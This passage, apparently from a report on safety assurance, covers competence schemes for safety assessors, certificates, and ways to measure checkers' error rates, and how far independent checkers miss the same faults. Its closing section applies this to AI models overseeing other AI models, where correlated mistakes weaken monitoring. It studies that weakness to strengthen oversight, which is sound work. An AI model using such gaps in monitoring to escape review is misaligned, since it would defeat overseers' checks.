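British engineers have spent more than 25 years filling this gap. According to Sandom's *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners* (2014), the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) published a set of competence criteria with HSE and the British Computer Society (BCS) in 1999 and revised it in 2007.

The criteria cover 12 areas of work, including hazard analysis, software, maintenance, independent assessment and the management of safety across a company. Each area has a list of tasks and a list of personal attributes. For software there are seven tasks, such as coding and specifying tests, and four attributes: knowledge of the regulations, knowledge of the application, teamwork and openness. A person can reach one of three levels in each task or attribute. The last column of this table applies the levels to the two valves:

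| Level | What the person can do | With the two valves |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised practitioner | Works on tasks while someone more senior checks the results; may have no earlier safety experience | Calculates the chance of failure from data that a colleague supplies |
| Practitioner | Works without detailed supervision and keeps up with developments | Notices that the valves share a liquid and looks for data on joint failures |
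| Expert | Takes overall responsibility, knows how past systems have failed and can handle new situations | Decides what to claim for a new type of valve with no failure record |

The evidence required also changes with the level. One project management task is to define a project's scope and safety significance. A supervised practitioner has to describe what information this takes and how to get it. A practitioner has to produce design documents, notes or minutes that show how people collected the information on real projects. An expert has to meet the same criterion as a practitioner, so the evidence for this task doesn't distinguish the two.

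HSE's 2007 guidance explains how an employer should use such criteria. The employer identifies the activities in which a mistake would be dangerous, groups them into roles and chooses criteria for each role. It then assesses each person, assigns them only work they have shown they can do, and monitors their performance. Each assessment has an expiry date and records any restrictions, such as a need for supervision. Staff should have the power to refuse work they haven't been assessed for. The guidance isn't compulsory, but a company that follows it will normally be doing enough to comply with British law. HSE's *Why is competence important?* still lists it.

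HSE advises employers to consider ways to depend less on competence. For example, a tool might prevent an engineer from multiplying two failure rates until they have entered a figure for joint failures. HSE also advises employers to keep monitoring experienced people, who may pick up bad habits or fall behind new technology without noticing.

The IET's 138-page *Code of Practice* (2016) sets out the competencies and evidence expected for specific tasks. The 61508 Association says many people found it daunting and recommends using selected parts. In 2022 the IET published a simpler framework to help companies get started.

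Some practitioners object to the three levels. One reply to Sandom's message, also headed *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners*, called them unworkable, arguing that using a technique, teaching it, buying it as an informed customer and reviewing someone else's use of it are separate competencies, which people acquire and demonstrate in different ways. This is a serious problem for assessors, whose job is mostly reviewing. An expert with 20 years' experience of calculating failure rates might still be poor at finding mistakes in other people's calculations. The IET criteria partly deal with this by treating independent assessment as a separate area, so a company doesn't have to infer an engineer's skill as an assessor from their skill as a designer.

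### One role: the independent safety assessor

ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) says assessors should judge whether the safety requirements are adequate, as well as whether the system meets them. It combines 15 IET assessor criteria with knowledge of the particular industry, its laws and its technology. Assessors need not be able to do everything they assess. For example, they may never have led a HAZOP (a structured meeting to find ways a plant could depart from its intended operation), but it helps to understand how one works.

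An owner who wanted an assessor for the two-valve system might describe part of the job as follows. The criteria follow ABB's in-house scheme, which Nunns, in *Functional Safety Assessments & IEC 61508*, describes:

| Task | Criterion | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the analysis of valve failures | Can find problems in a safety analysis and tell when it needs more work | Reports on earlier assessments of similar plants | Practitioner |
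| Question the project team | Is persistent without being confrontational | Feedback from someone who observed an assessment | Supervised practitioner, with a senior colleague present |
| Decide whether the system is safe enough | Can reach a clear judgement and give reasons for it | Conclusions of past assessments, and an interview about them | Expert |

The ISA Working Group also accepts training records, qualifications, peer-reviewed papers and work on standards committees as evidence of competence, but says that training alone is not sufficient. The assessor in overall charge usually needs a set number of years in the industry or a qualification such as Chartered Engineer. When a team does the assessment, its members must have the necessary competence between them, so one might know valves and another software.

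The framework has two weak points. First, the behavioural skills it lists for assessors include resisting improper influence and recognising when their independence is at risk, but it says buyers don't usually specify behaviour when hiring. Buyers may therefore get good evidence of a candidate's technical knowledge and none about whether the candidate will stand up to the project manager. Second, buyers must be competent to judge the evidence or hire a safety adviser to help, but a buyer who can't judge an assessor may not be able to judge an adviser either.

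ABB's scheme relies less on documents. The company builds safety systems in 25 countries and needed assessors in all of them. Candidates must have at least two years' experience of safety projects and submit evidence that they have seven core competencies. A local manager and the company's global safety manager review this evidence. Successful candidates become provisional assessors and take a three-day course. They spend two thirds of the course working in groups on documents from a real project, in which the trainers have planted errors and omissions. Experienced assessors then observe the candidates on actual assessments before ABB gives them full status.

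Planting errors is the best feature of the scheme, because it tests whether someone can recognise a wrong result. Nunns doesn't report how many planted errors the candidates find, or whether missing too many would stop someone from becoming an assessor. And because the candidates look for errors in groups, a weak candidate may benefit from a strong colleague.

### The certificates

Many engineers also hold a personal certificate in functional safety. The oldest international one is the Certified Functional Safety Expert, or CFSE, which engineers from TÜV SÜD and the safety company exida developed in 2000. The lower-level Certified Functional Safety Professional, or CFSP, came out of a programme that TÜV SÜD launched in 2008, and exida runs both. TÜV Rheinland, a separate company, started its own programme in 2004. Generowicz compared these with certificates from the International Society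 of Automation, an American professional body. The requirements are those of late 2012:

| Certificate | Entry | Course and assessment | What the issuer claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV Rheinland FS Engineer | Engineering degree or equivalent, and three years in functional safety | Typically three days in a classroom and an exam on the fourth | Knowledge of the standards and how to apply them |
| TÜV Rheinland FS Expert | Qualified engineer with ten years in functional safety | No exam; the candidate writes a complete course and exam for others | Specialist knowledge and competence |
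| CFSP | Work experience, with three years' credit for an engineering degree | Exam; self-study allowed | Thorough understanding, for people who carry out safety work |
| CFSE | Work experience, with the same credit and one more year for licensed engineers | Exam with a pass mark of 80 percent; self-study allowed | Proof of competence, for people who lead and review complex work |
| International Society of Automation, SIS Expert | Three certificates, the second and third with prerequisites | Courses of four, two and two days, each with a multiple-choice exam | Education only |

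The exams differ in whether they treat the standards as having one correct reading. The CFSE and the American certificates do, and their exams are fixed. TÜV Rheinland regards the standards as open to interpretation, so it requires classroom debate and lets each trainer write their own course and exam, which it then checks. A fixed exam makes candidates' marks comparable. TÜV Rheinland's approach gives candidates more practice in arguing about unclear cases, but one trainer's exam may be harder to pass than another's, and trainers have a commercial reason not to fail too many customers.

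Generowicz doesn't compare how long the certificates last or what holders must do to renew them. An employer can set its own interval. STFC, a British research organisation, requires in *SC40* a review of staff's functional safety training at least every five years and treats competence separately.

When asked which of these certificates best measures competence, Generowicz answers "none of them". This answer goes against Generowicz's own interest, because Generowicz holds the TÜV Rheinland expert certificate, which in practice goes to people who run its courses. The International Society of Automation says the same of its own certificates. INERIS, a French institute for industrial safety, claims more for its Quali-SIL scheme, which it says certifies an individual's competence under IEC 61511.

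### ISO/IEC 17024

ISO/IEC 17024:2012 is an international standard for organisations that certify people, such as welders, accountants or safety engineers. It defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. The certifier must first identify the tasks a job involves and the competence they require, then derive the entry conditions, exam and renewal rules from that analysis. If the job includes reviewing failure data, the certifier needs some way to assess whether candidates can do it.

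The standard also treats selling both training and certification as a threat to impartiality, which the certifier must manage. Anyone who trained or examined a candidate cannot decide whether to certify that person. Certifiers must have rules for renewing certificates, and for suspending or withdrawing them from people who no longer meet the requirements. An accreditation body can check whether a certifier does all this.

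The International Society of Automation, as quoted by Generowicz, similarly distinguishes certificate programmes, which show that someone has mastered a course, from certification programmes, which start from a job analysis and test what the job needs. A buyer can therefore learn more by asking how a certifier chose its exam questions than from the word "expert" in the title.

ISO/IEC 17024 regulates the certifier's procedures, so it has the same weakness as process evidence about software. A certifier could follow every procedure and still use an exam that good and bad assessors pass equally often.

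### Certify the person or manage the work?

Supporters of personal certification argue that an employer shouldn't be the only judge of its own staff. A company with a project due and nobody else to assign will be tempted to find its people competent. An outside certifier has less reason to do so, and a certificate gives a customer or regulator something to check without reading an employee's whole work history. An engineer who changes jobs also keeps the certificate and doesn't have to be assessed from scratch.

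HSE, by contrast, advises companies not to accept certificates in place of their own assessment, though a certificate can reduce the work involved. The company should ask whether the exam came straight after the course, since it may then show only short-term memory. It should also ask whether the exam covered real experience and the kind of work the person will do. A certificate earned on chemical plants, for example, is weak evidence that someone can assess railway signals.

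Generowicz's company, I&E Systems, has managed competence this way since 2004. Engineers claim particular competencies, and a trained assessor checks the evidence, usually documents they produced at work. When a project starts, the manager matches each activity to people with the right competence and assigns supervisors to those who need them. Supervised staff may not approve documents. A rule like this addresses one of the failures in the Nimrod case, where a junior person worked on the safety case without adequate supervision, a problem that certifying that person would not have fixed.

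HSE has the better argument about what makes someone competent, since only the employer can see a person's daily work and match it to a task. But this leaves the employer judging itself. HSE asks that assessors be impartial "as far as possible" and that companies check the assessors' competence, but in a firm of ten people the assessor may be the candidate's friend or boss. For ordinary engineering work, that is probably acceptable if someone audits the records. An assessor whose approval lets a dangerous plant start up should have an outside examination as well as the employer's assessment.

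### Recall and judgement

The usual objection to examinations is that they test recall, while assessing a safety case takes judgement. Generowicz thinks an exam can show whether candidates understand common-cause failures, such as residue that jams two valves, and can calculate a failure probability. Generowicz doesn't think an exam can practicably show whether they can inspect software, judge another person's competence or tell how far to trust failure data.

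Someone who answers an exam question about common-cause failures perfectly may still overlook the two valves in a 300-page safety report, because nothing in the report prompts them to think about such failures as the exam question did.

That is an argument against one kind of exam. An examiner could hand each candidate a flawed safety analysis, without saying what the errors are or how many there are, and mark them on what they find. ABB already has suitable material. Such an exam would cost more to write and mark than multiple-choice questions, and candidates would pass the answers on, so examiners would have to keep changing the errors.

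There is little evidence on whether today's certificates predict good work. Generowicz says competence-based assessment has worked well in Australia for at least 15 years but gives no accident or error rates, and neither Generowicz nor Nunns compares the work of certified and uncertified engineers.

A small study could test whether certified engineers find more errors than uncertified ones by giving both groups the same safety case with 20 planted errors. If the certified engineers found 70 percent of the errors and the others 60 percent, about 20 people in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference, though more would be needed if skill varied widely within the groups. The two groups would need similar experience, because some certificates require years of practice, and that practice might explain the better results.

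## The view that a checker's error rate must be measured

Certificates, separate reporting lines and tool qualification are indirect evidence that a checker makes few mistakes. The direct way to find out is to give the checker work that contains known faults and count how many it misses. People who favour measurement don't object to these safeguards, but they don't think any of them can replace a measured error rate.

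Fingerprint examination shows why a checker's error rate must be measured. An examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person and decides whether the same finger made both. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs each, from a pool of 744 pairs whose true origin the researchers knew. When the same finger had made both prints, the examiners wrongly decided that it hadn't in 7.5 percent of comparisons. About 85 percent of the examiners made this mistake at least once, although 65 percent had said they weren't aware of ever having made it since their training.

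Certified fingerprint examiners reached definite conclusions more often than uncertified ones, but they didn't miss significantly fewer matches, and neither did examiners with more years of experience. The study shows that a sensible-looking credential can fail to predict accuracy, and that people will only find this out by testing. It doesn't show that safety certificates are worthless, because comparing fingerprints is a much narrower task than assessing a chemical plant, where knowledge of valves or software may matter more.

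### Ways to measure a checker

A known-answer test runs the checker on cases whose correct verdict is already known. Santhanam and colleagues tested coverage tools this way with 165 Ada programs, and random programs exposed bugs in compilers the same way. The test has to include sound cases as well as faulty ones, because a checker that rejects everything would pass a test with only faulty cases.

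In fault seeding, someone plants faults in real work. Suppose a reviewer of a shutdown program finds 15 of 20 planted faults and also reports 30 real ones. If the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, the reviewer has found three quarters of those too, so the program had about 40 real faults and about 10 remain.

An organisation can run a blind re-check without knowing the correct answers. A second person examines a sample of finished work without knowing the first person's verdict, and the organisation counts the disagreements. The blinding matters. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe a European study of firearms examiners in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner had not seen the first one's conclusion.

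Re-checks can also show whether people repeat their own mistakes. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), the same researchers retested 72 of their examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated about 90 percent of their definite decisions but only 30 percent of their missed matches. Many of the misses were therefore probably lapses that a second look would catch.

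Testing and calibration laboratories already have to do some of this under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for their competence. Clause 7.7.1 lists 11 internal checks, such as measuring a reference material or testing blind samples, and each laboratory picks the ones that suit its work. Clause 7.7.2 requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories. They often do this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends them similar items and compares their answers. In BMTA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Ensuring the Validity of Results* (2021), Trevor Thompson, who helped draft the standard, explains that internal checks can't reveal a defective procedure that everyone in the laboratory follows. Accreditation bodies enforce the clause. TTLABS (2024), for example, requires its laboratories to take part in any appropriate schemes available.

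A common way to score a measurement is the E*n* ratio, which divides the difference between two laboratories' results by their combined uncertainty:

E*n* = (*x* − *x*ref) / √(*U*² + *U*ref²)

A result between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. If a laboratory measures a pressure as 10.12 bar with an uncertainty of 0.08, and a reference laboratory gets 10.00 bar with an uncertainty of 0.06, the ratio is 0.12 / 0.10, or 1.2, and the laboratory fails. If it had claimed an uncertainty of 0.16, the same measurement would have scored 0.7 and passed. Customers therefore need to check the claimed uncertainty as well as whether the laboratory passed.

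### How many faults a test needs

Suppose a checker's miss rate is *m* and a test contains *n* different faults. If the misses are independent, the chance that the checker catches every fault is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*. As with the error-free compiler runs needed to support a claim of confidence from use, the 95 percent upper bound is the value of *m* that brings this chance down to 0.05:

(1 − *m*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

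Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

A checker that catches all 100 faults in a test has therefore shown a miss rate below about 3 percent. To show a rate below 1 percent, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which is 298.1, so the test needs 299 faults without a miss. If the checker misses one, the test needs 473 faults in total. Bringing the braking program's risk down to one in a thousand would require a miss rate of 0.004, and showing that rate takes about 750 faults without a miss.

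A coverage tool can process 299 cases in minutes. If a human assessor needs an hour for each case, 299 faulty cases and as many sound ones would take about 15 weeks of full-time work. Studies of people therefore usually pool results from many participants, and the pooled rate may not describe any one of them. Ulery and colleagues counted six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or about 0.1 percent. But each examiner saw only about 33 such pairs, so even a perfect score showed only that the examiner's own rate was below about 9 percent. In a later study of 156 examiners, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), the rate of false matches was 0.2 percent, and one participant made most of them.

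Smaller tests are still useful. A team that doesn't know whether its checker misses 10 percent of faults or 50 percent can usually find out by planting 20 faults. If the team assumes 50 percent when the checker misses six or more, and 10 percent otherwise, it will be wrong at most about 2 percent of the time.

### Planted faults and real ones

These calculations assume that the faults in the test resemble the faults in real work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to ensure this in a series of exercises for static analysis tools. Toolmakers ran their tools on programs that NIST supplied, and NIST compared the warnings with a list of known bugs. According to *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, NIST wanted test programs that combined real code, many bugs and a known correct answer for each. For the sixth exercise, it planned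 to get all three by planting realistic bugs in production software.

*SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) reports how 11 tools performed on one of the programs tested, an old version of the network traffic analyser Wireshark. It contained 75 known bugs, 49 real and 26 planted. Three tools found none of them. The best tool found 17, or 23 percent, and the eight tools that found any averaged 16 percent. NIST also ran the tools on a corrected version of the program, to see whether they could tell a bug from its repair. One tool that had found 13 bugs gave the same warning about the repaired code for six of them.

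The eight tools found 29 percent of the planted bugs on average, but only 9 percent of the real ones. The gap was much wider for some tools:

| Tool | Planted bugs found, of 26 | Real bugs found, of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 9 |
| F | 11 | 1 |
| G | 8 | 0 |

A buyer who tested these tools only on the planted bugs would have chosen tool F and thought C and G equally good. One reason for the gap is that ten of the planted bugs were simple, compared with six of the real ones. Other planted bugs were unreasonably hard to find, and nine followed a pattern that is nearly impossible to detect without running the program. NIST warns against using the results to rank tools. The makers ran the tools in 2018 and 2019, so the figures don't describe current products.

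Testing only on real bugs from public records would avoid this problem, but those records contain only the bugs that somebody has found. If the remaining bugs are harder to find, the tool's true miss rate is higher than the measured one.

### People who know they are being tested

An ordinary static analysis tool works the same way in a test as in routine use, but people may take more care when they are being tested. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes how some laboratories analyse a test sample several times and report the average, though they would analyse a customer's sample only once.

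The test may also be too easy. Scurich and Albright examine the commercial proficiency tests for firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet. Error rates on these tests are usually 1 percent or less, and the president of the company that sells them has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. In 2023 the company sent out a harder test, in which three of the bullets were not fired by the same gun as the sample but were not obviously different in type. Of the 840 answers about these bullets, 161 (19 percent) were false matches and nearly half were "inconclusive", which the company scored as correct. Of the definite answers, 37 percent were wrong.

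Some of the examiners had assumed that a test must contain a match, and some of the bullets were poorly marked, so 19 percent may overstate the errors in ordinary casework. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, which covered 173 examiners and 8,640 comparisons it describes as challenging, reported a false-match rate for bullets of about 0.7 percent, a difference of nearly 30 times. An error rate therefore means little without a description of the test cases and of how the test scored people who declined to answer.

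Blind tests deal with the problem of analysts taking extra care when they know they are being tested. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a separate quality division makes up cases, packages them like police evidence and slips them into the normal workload. *The Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2021) reports that analysts completed 901 such cases in a little over three years and recognised only 51 as tests. All 901 results were satisfactory. The 3/*n* rule, applied to the 850 unrecognised cases, gives an upper bound of about 0.35 percent on the rate of unsatisfactory results.

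But a satisfactory result isn't necessarily a correct one. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) found no false matches or false exclusions in the centre's firearms section. However, in 106 of 143 comparisons of items from different guns, the examiners answered "inconclusive", which the centre accepts as satisfactory if the evidence is poor enough to justify it. The examiners therefore often failed to clear a gun that wasn't involved.

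Blind tests can also reveal causes of error other than the person being tested. In CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), Houston's examiners reported no match for 41 percent of test prints whose source was in the database. Only two of these mistakes occurred when the search software had listed the right person, and the software included that person in its top ten only 42 percent of the time. An ordinary test, in which examiners compare two prints supplied to them, doesn't involve the search software and so would have missed the main cause.

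Safety assessors are harder to test this way because they interview the project team and visit the site, so an invented chemical plant would not work as a test case. But a company could insert a few errors into the calculations of a real safety case, provided someone kept a list of them and made sure they were all removed before anyone relied on the document.

### When nobody knows the right answer

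An assessor's overall verdict is much harder to check than a calculation. Suppose an assessor judges ten safety cases a year, and one in five has a serious flaw. After 30 years the assessor has seen 60 flawed cases, so even catching all of them would show only that the miss rate is below about 5 percent. And nobody could confirm that the assessor had caught them all, because many of the flaws would never cause an accident.

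Researchers can still measure how often assessors disagree. If two assessors give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Agreement is weaker evidence about their accuracy, since both may be wrong.

Few such studies exist, and their results are not encouraging. Westgard QC's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* describes an experiment by Shebl, Franklin and Barber, who had two groups assess the same hospital process using failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways a process can fail and scores how serious each would be. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, the groups did not reach similar conclusions about the failures or their severity. Two groups are a very small sample, but the method is widely used, and a hazard that one competent group leaves out may never appear in the safety case.

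In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 controls, differed by one level on 11, and differed by more on the remaining one. If each control has a single correct score, at least 12 of their 60 scores, or 20 percent, were wrong. They disagreed mostly when a document described a control but there was no evidence that anyone enforced it. Safety assessors often have to judge such cases too.

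Sometimes people disagree so much that their answers can't serve as a reference at all. *VeeReview* (2026) tested an automated method for judging how developers and AI agents had verified changes to code, and used human raters' verdicts as the correct answers. The raters' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.154, far below the 0.61 that the study had set as its minimum. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

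κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because two reviewers who each approve 90 percent of documents at random will agree 82 percent of the time. The automated method also missed its own target, but the reference was too poor for the study to measure how accurate the method was.

How much a regime can measure therefore depends on where the correct answer comes from:

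| Checker's task | Source of the correct answer | What a regime can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring coverage or finding bugs with a tool | Programs with known coverage or known bugs | Miss rate, from hundreds of cases |
| Measuring a physical quantity | A reference material or a more accurate laboratory | Size of the error |
| Reviewing a calculation or design | Planted errors, or real ones found later | Rough miss rate, from tens of cases |
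| Listing a system's hazards | No complete list; accidents reveal some omissions | Disagreement between teams |
| Judging that a system is acceptably safe | Usually none, if failures are rare | Disagreement between assessors |

Regimes could reasonably require a measured error rate for the first three tasks, along with the number and kind of cases used to measure it. For the last two, they still have to rely on separation and competence. Testing assessors on the smaller tasks is informative for these too, because an assessor who misses half the planted errors in a set of calculations is unlikely to judge the whole safety case well.

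## Do separate checkers make separate mistakes?

Rules that require an independent checker assume that the second person or tool will catch most of what the first one missed. Critics reply that some faults are hard for everybody to find, so even independent checkers will tend to miss the same ones. Both sides accept that a second checker usually helps, but they disagree about how much, and the remaining risk can differ by a factor of ten depending on the answer.

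Consider again a thousand braking programs, of which 200 contain a dangerous fault, and a checker with a miss rate of 0.1. That checker passes the 800 sound programs and 20 faulty ones. The team then hires a second checker, also with a miss rate of 0.1, and accepts only the programs that both pass:

| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Faulty programs among those accepted | Chance that an accepted program is faulty |
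|---|---|---|
| A tenth, because their errors are unrelated | 2 of 802 | 0.25% |
| Half | 10 of 810 | 1.2% |
| All | 20 of 820 | 2.4% |

If the second checker misses every error the first one misses, using both catches no more errors than using the first alone. Each checker's own miss rate is 0.1 in every row, so testing the checkers one at a time can't show which row applies.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

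The best-known evidence concerns programmers rather than checkers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and the system runs all the versions and acts on the majority answer. Its advocates expected the versions to fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

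Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked alone from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each was given a different set so that the tests wouldn't filter out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested version.

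The programs were good, failing about 700 of the million tests on average, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so attending the same university doesn't explain this. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Californian program 936 times, and they failed on the same test 325 times, compared with about twice if their failures had been unrelated.

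About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared ones tended to be subtle. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. One such program failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Even the programmer with the most experience of real-time software had several faults in common with others.

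Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed a "casual programming process", that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much variety. They also said UCLA's own experiment had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before its programs were accepted.

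Knight and Leveson point out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They add that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, so it left less room for variety than their own specification did. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

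Their best reply is that two faults can differ and still cause failures on the same input. Some of the programs failed together because of faults in completely different parts of the code. Similarly, Lean's kernel and a separately written checker both accepted the false proof of 2026 because of unrelated bugs. Counting identical faults is therefore a poor way to estimate how often two checkers will fail together.

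The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code work differently from an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that their result applied to every program. But there is no evidence that better methods would remove the overlap in mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults and concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would have made little difference.

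The same data also support having several versions. On average, a majority vote among three of the programs failed on about 40 tests in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*.

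### Why hard cases produce shared misses

Two people can work entirely separately and still miss the same faults. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, and the same argument applies to checkers that miss faults.

Let *m*(*x*) be the share of all suitable checkers who would miss a particular fault *x*. This measures how hard the fault is to find. If a team picks two checkers at random, the chance that both miss fault *x* is *m*(*x*)². For a fault picked at random, the chance is the average of *m*(*x*)² over all faults. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

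P(both miss) = (mean of *m*)² + variance of *m*

Multiplying the two miss rates gives only the first term. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find.

Suppose half the faults are easy, with a miss rate of 0.02 for each checker, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 0.38. The mean miss rate is 0.20, so multiplying gives 0.04 as the share of faults that both checkers miss. The correct share is the average of 0.02² and 0.38², which is about 0.072. The difference is the variance of the miss rate, 0.18² or about 0.032. The share is higher because 95 percent of the faults the first checker misses are hard, so the second checker misses about 36 percent of the faults the first one missed, rather than 20 percent.

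The error can be much larger when nearly all cases are easy and a few are very hard. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 5,800 demands in a million. Multiplying the failure rates of two such programs gives 34 joint failures in a million demands. The true figure is 3,700, about 110 times as many, so the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

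Adding checkers can raise the chance of missing a fault if they decide by majority. Suppose 60 percent of checkers would miss a certain fault. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, a majority of three will miss it 65 percent of the time and a majority of five 68 percent. Letting any one checker reject the work avoids this but causes more false alarms.

### Choosing a checker who works differently

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both checkers come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions developed by deliberately different methods. If one checker uses method A and the other method B, each fault has two difficulties, and the formula becomes:

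P(both miss) = (mean of *m*A) × (mean of *m*B) + covariance of *m*A and *m*B

The covariance is positive if the same faults are hard for both methods and negative if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. Suppose half the faults are arithmetic errors and half are misread requirements. An analysis tool misses 2 percent of the arithmetic errors and 38 percent of the misread requirements, and an engineer who knows the plant has the opposite rates. Each misses 20 percent of all faults, but both miss the same fault in 0.76 percent of cases, less than a fifth of the 4 percent expected if their errors were independent.

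Real methods seldom complement each other this well. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They do think it is reasonable to expect some difference between methods, and any difference helps if the methods are equally good on average. Adding a much weaker method may help less than adding a second checker who uses the same method as the first. For example, if method B misses 40 percent of every kind of fault, A and B together miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for two checkers who both use method A.

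The idea also applies to hardware. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that if components' failure rates vary with their surroundings, the components fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would predict. For example, two valves that carry the same sticky liquid may both stick, though a second valve of a different design might not.

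Keeping teams apart can also let mistakes through. Airbus used separately developed software for the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between the software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Boeing did use different processors. This seems a sensible compromise if the requirements are the main worry, since two teams that correctly implement the same wrong requirement will both produce the wrong behaviour.

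### Two arguments for the same claim

A safety case can also have two "legs", or separate lines of argument for the same claim. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood) examined how much confidence a second leg adds. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) later worked through an example in which the claim is that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. One leg is a long series of tests without a failure, and the other is a formal verification that the program meets its specification.

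The testing leg depends on the oracle, which decides whether each output is right, and the verification leg depends on the specification. If the same misunderstanding affects both the oracle and the specification, both legs fail. In one version of the example, each leg alone leaves a 12 percent chance that the claim is false. Multiplying the two chances would give 1.4 percent for the pair, but Littlewood and Wright's model gives 4.5 percent.

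The overlap can greatly change how much doubt remains about the claim. In another version, there is a one-in-five chance that the specification is wrong. The remaining doubt is 0.02 percent if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8 percent, over 400 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases. An assessor should therefore ask where the oracle came from. If the engineer who wrote the specification also worked out the expected test results, the second leg supports the claim much less than it appears to.

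Good test results can reduce confidence. In one case, an assessor starts 99.6 percent confident in the claim, but that confidence falls to 66.8 percent after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure.

This happens because the assessor's starting beliefs imply that even a good system would fail about seven of those tests. Either the system is much better than expected or the oracle is missing failures, so a perfect score raises the chance that the oracle is faulty from 0.6 percent to 47 percent. A faulty oracle makes a faulty specification more likely, and a system built to a faulty specification is probably unsafe.

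Adding a second leg to an argument can also lower confidence. In another case, tests alone raise confidence from 80 percent to 99.96 percent and verification alone raises it to 96.6 percent, but the two together raise it to only 96.7 percent. By contrast, if either of two diverse safety systems can shut down the plant, the pair is never less reliable than one of them alone.

Littlewood and Wright searched for these cases by computer and concede that some of the starting beliefs look unrealistic. They also assumed, pessimistically, that a faulty oracle passes everything. The examples therefore show that a clean test report is only as good as the reasons for trusting the oracle, not that assessors should worry about every clean report. A team can strengthen those reasons with little effort by planting a few faults in the program and confirming that the tests fail.

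### AI models that check AI models

A developer that uses one AI model to check another faces the same problem, because many models learn from similar data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measure how much models' mistakes overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a score called CAPA. CAPA has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracy.

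Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right 64 percent of the time and both would choose the same wrong answer 1.3 percent of the time, so they would agree on 65.3 percent of the questions. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity score is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Independent models would score zero, and identical, fully confident ones would score 1. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

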